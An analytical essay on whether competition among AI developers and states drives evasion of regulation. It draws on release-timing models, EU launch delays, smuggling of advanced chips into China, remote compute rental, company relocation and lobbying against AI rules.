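In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) argues that compulsory delays make AI products worse. In the model, two firms each choose when to release an AI system. A system gets better and safer the longer a firm works on it, but the first firm to release takes a larger share of the market, 70 percent in the main example. A firm with no rival would wait until its system reached 91 percent of its maximum quality, but two competing firms both release at 32 percent because each fears that the other will release first.

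Qi then adds a compulsory wait between announcing a finished system and releasing it, during which the firm can't improve the system. According to the paper, firms announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, so they release a worse system on the same date as before. A wait half as long as the original development time would cut quality from 32 to 17 percent.

The paper's equations don't support this result. The wait postpones a firm's profits by the same amount whether it leads or follows, so it reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. A firm decides when to announce by comparing those two payoffs, so the wait doesn't change its decision. Both firms should announce on the date when they would otherwise have released, and release a system of the same quality later. In the main example, releasing at 32 percent quality does more harm than good, so postponing the release improves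 welfare slightly, by Qi's measure.

A national rule may bind only one of the two firms. The payoffs in Qi's model imply that the firm that has to wait then gives up on being first and takes its time. Its unregulated rival releases first but hurries less than before, because nobody is about to overtake it. The foreign firm takes the lead, as critics of such rules warn, but both systems are better than they would have been without the rule. Qi instead predicts that firms in countries with compulsory waits will announce earlier and release worse systems than firms elsewhere.

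China could provide a test. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment before release. Researchers could check whether Chinese developers stop work on their systems earlier than comparable developers elsewhere. A difference in quality alone would be weak evidence, since Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips.

Qi's result on minimum standards is sounder. If firms may not release a system below a set quality, they can't gain by rushing out a worse one. But Qi points out that EU standards apply only within the EU, so firms could release earlier elsewhere.

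### Late launches in Europe

Several companies have done this, though mostly because of laws on privacy and competition.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023, in the US and UK | July 2023 |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that handle images | September 2024 | License excluded EU users |

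Google postponed Bard's European launch after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator, and Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for delaying its AI features in the EU. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its image models from Europe because of the "unpredictable nature" of regulation there. Italy's privacy regulator acted after ChatGPT had launched, ordering OpenAI to stop using Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023 and restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks.

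Bard, Apple Intelligence and Sora reached the EU within about five months of their first release. That fits the compliance condition, since the EU has about 450 million people and few companies would give up so large a market. Meta's case fits too, because it gave its Llama models away and so lost little revenue by withholding them. Meta did bring its AI assistant, which supports its advertising business, to the EU in March 2025, at first with fewer features. The late launches count against the strongest version of the Brussels effect, since the companies released these products elsewhere while they were still dealing with European law.

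The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, so Meta's refusal isn't evasion. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a developer with revenue of $40 billion.

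Developers' willingness to sign the code is weak evidence against a race. The code mainly requires risk assessments, documentation and incident reports, so developers that already had safety policies could meet much of it without slowing down. The prediction of a Brussels effect has more support, since OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 covers both European and Californian law.

In July 2026 the EU postponed other parts of the Act before they took effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, will now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026. Because the EU changed the timetable itself, the postponement is not a case of companies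 evading the rules. It is also weak evidence about frontier developers, since the high-risk duties concern how organizations use AI more than how developers train it. Qi notes that the European bodies writing the technical standards had repeatedly missed their deadlines, which gave the EU a reason for delay unrelated to a race.

Competition has two opposite effects on a developer considering withholding a product from the EU. It raises the cost of delay, but also the cost of leaving, because rivals would take the customers. If developers with close rivals in Europe stayed away longer than those without, that would therefore count against the race account. The ordinary profit motive can explain everything in the table. A company with no competitors would also launch late where it had legal work to finish, and might not offer a free product there.

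### Restricted chips in China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and there is strong evidence of evasion. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would make the smuggled share closer to a quarter, but the two totals may refer to different dates.

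Trade records also suggest smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons.

The authorities have caught some of the trade, usually late. *5G CATS* (2026) describes two American cases. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over exports that had allegedly begun in October 2022. On October 1, 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server company, accused of sending more than $300 million of servers to China. That is slightly less than the amount that reportedly reached restricted destinations in an average month in mid-2025. Malaysia has required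 permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports one seizure, worth about 0.4 percent of the gap in the trade figures.

Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents, or 45 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate. The trade is therefore fairly visible eventually, but the compliance condition depends on the chance of a penalty, and smuggling that the press reports two years later may never lead to one.

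Chinese companies also use restricted chips remotely, by renting computing power in other countries. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Renting resembles relocation, except that the developer moves only its computing abroad.

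Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing their sale there in December 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

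There is less evidence linking AI developers themselves to smuggled chips. Financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Chinese models. These signs don't show that anyone broke the law, because the developers could have rented the chips abroad. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

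American policy has moved toward both looser and tighter controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain chips and began judging applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In November, BIS (2026) said a new rule would prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions by renting computing power and using it remotely.

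The new rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or with an ultimate parent there. It also requires a license for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

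The deadline will test the compliance condition. If Chinese developers can no longer legally rent computing power abroad, smuggled chips become more valuable to them, so smuggling should rise unless enforcement also improves. If rentals fell but smuggling stayed flat with no change in enforcement, the condition would have failed the test.

Even a rise in smuggling would not show that a race was the cause. Most smugglers are resellers, who earn a margin whatever their customers do with the chips. Most Chinese developers have little American business to lose and are hard for American courts to reach, so M and qF are both small for them. They would have reason to buy smuggled chips even without competitors. The race account makes the more specific prediction that developers with close rivals will pay more for these chips than other users do, and will buy more after a rival pulls ahead. If universities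 and banks were just as eager to buy them, scarcity would be enough to explain the smuggling.

### What the controls do to a race between states

The export controls are also part of the competition between governments, because they are meant to keep China behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, helps explain when keeping a rival behind makes a race safer.

A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates a laggard's choice between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until it is safer. Suppose a disaster does a state 1 unit of harm, losing the race does it e units, where e is its enmity, and winning does it none. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 40 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of losing. The average harm from deploying is therefore 0.1 + 0.5e.

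A laggard is most dangerous when it expects to lose by waiting but could still win by cutting corners. If it would have an even chance of winning by waiting, its expected loss from waiting is 0.5e, and it never gambles. If it is sure to lose by waiting, the expected loss is e, and it gambles whenever enmity exceeds 0.2. If it is so far behind that deploying now would give it only a 2 percent chance of winning, it gambles only if enmity exceeds about 0.83.

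Export controls could therefore reduce the danger if they left China unable to compete, or increase it if they left China able to compete but convinced that it was losing. Leaky controls may increase the danger, because smuggled and rented chips keep Chinese developers capable while the Chinese government can still see from the controls that the United States intends to stay ahead. Whether this makes China more reckless depends on how it judges its chances and how much it minds losing, neither of which outsiders can observe directly.

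Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits and has a 10 percent chance of winning if it deploys now. If deploying carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, the laggard deploys only if enmity exceeds 0.5. Research that halves the chance of disaster lowers that threshold to 0.33. At an enmity of 0.4, the research raises the chance of disaster from zero to 5 percent, because the laggard now deploys. This resembles Gan's result on safety spending, but here the extra danger comes from a decision to deploy rather than from faster research. If the laggard would deploy anyway, making the technology safer always helps.

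*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models the opposite of export controls. The leading state shares some discoveries, and in exchange the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two states. A government could try this by offering access to chips in exchange for limits on the most dangerous systems, but it would need a way to check that the laggard complied.

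### Who moves and who stays

A developer that dislikes the rules at home can move its headquarters. The best-known recent moves have been out of China. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry then said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export law. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated videos of people speaking, had earlier moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles.

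Both companies had commercial reasons to leave China. They wanted foreign customers and American investors, and US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI had made it harder to raise American money from inside the country. So they were moving at least partly to get away from American rules about China, rather than Chinese rules about AI. Neither was among the developers of China's most capable models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were, and they kept their headquarters in China.

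That pattern counts against the idea that a race drives relocation. If it did, the developers closest to the frontier should be the first to leave a country whose rules slow them down. But governments may also try hardest to keep those developers, and their staff, data centers and customers are costly to move. The evidence for this idea would be stronger if companies with close rivals abroad led a series of moves soon after a country imposed a rule that slowed development. If companies instead kept moving toward investors and customers regardless of AI rules, the ordinary pursuit of profit would be enough to explain the moves.

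Governments are also making it harder for AI companies to leave. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to foreigners' use of them through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

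Under the draft, a Chinese developer could still sell worldwide from a data center in China, but taking a restricted model abroad could require permission. This requirement and the American rule on rented computing would both restrict Chinese developers' use of foreign data centers. The commerce ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. A government trying to keep its position in a race would probably write similar rules, so it's unclear from the draft which motive matters more.

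American developers could face the same obstacle. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a license to export Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not have escaped such an order by moving abroad, because taking the models along would itself have been an export. BIS had added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list in January 2025 and formally removed them in November 2026. But *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that the government kept its underlying legal powers when it abandoned the 2025 rule.

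California's frontier AI law, passed in September 2025, is a weaker test. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after it passed, but Qi notes that the law requires only disclosure, so it gave them little reason to move. A better test would be a state law that imposed a long delay only on developers based there.

### Lobbying to change the rules

Developers can also lobby a government to weaken or drop a rule. In 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. By the compliance condition, leaving so large a market would rarely be profitable, but a developer loses almost nothing by threatening to leave. The threat should therefore be counted as lobbying rather than as an attempted withdrawal.

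Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use the race as an argument against regulation. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate removed the ban that July, by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

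Even a company that asks for regulation may want federal law to override state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), a confidential bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress would have replaced some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording, which it called "not precise enough". Companies have a reason to want a single national rule whether or not they are in a race, because it would save them from meeting fifty different ones. But a national rule could also be weaker than the strictest state law, so its details matter more than the principle of having one.

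Abiri questions whether deregulation would bring a lasting advantage. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, the months a developer saves by avoiding a rule are worth less than advocates of deregulation assume. The objection is weaker if a short lead can win customers who stay, or if AI speeds up its own development so much that small leads grow.

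Under the race account, a developer has less reason to lobby against a common rule than to break it. In the invented example, a three-month delay costs a developer $600 million if its rivals don't wait, and $240 million if they all have to wait, because then nobody loses customers to the others. So the developer would gain up to $600 million by secretly breaking a rule that its rivals obeyed, but only $240 million if the government abolished the rule for everyone. A developer that cared only about staying ahead would gain nothing from abolition.

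Foreign rivals change this calculation, because American companies could lose customers to Chinese ones under a rule that binds only American companies. The EU's AI Act binds both American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so the response to it can help test whether developers who cite Chinese competition are sincere. If an American developer fights such a rule as hard as one that binds only American companies, the cost of complying probably matters more to it than losing ground to China.
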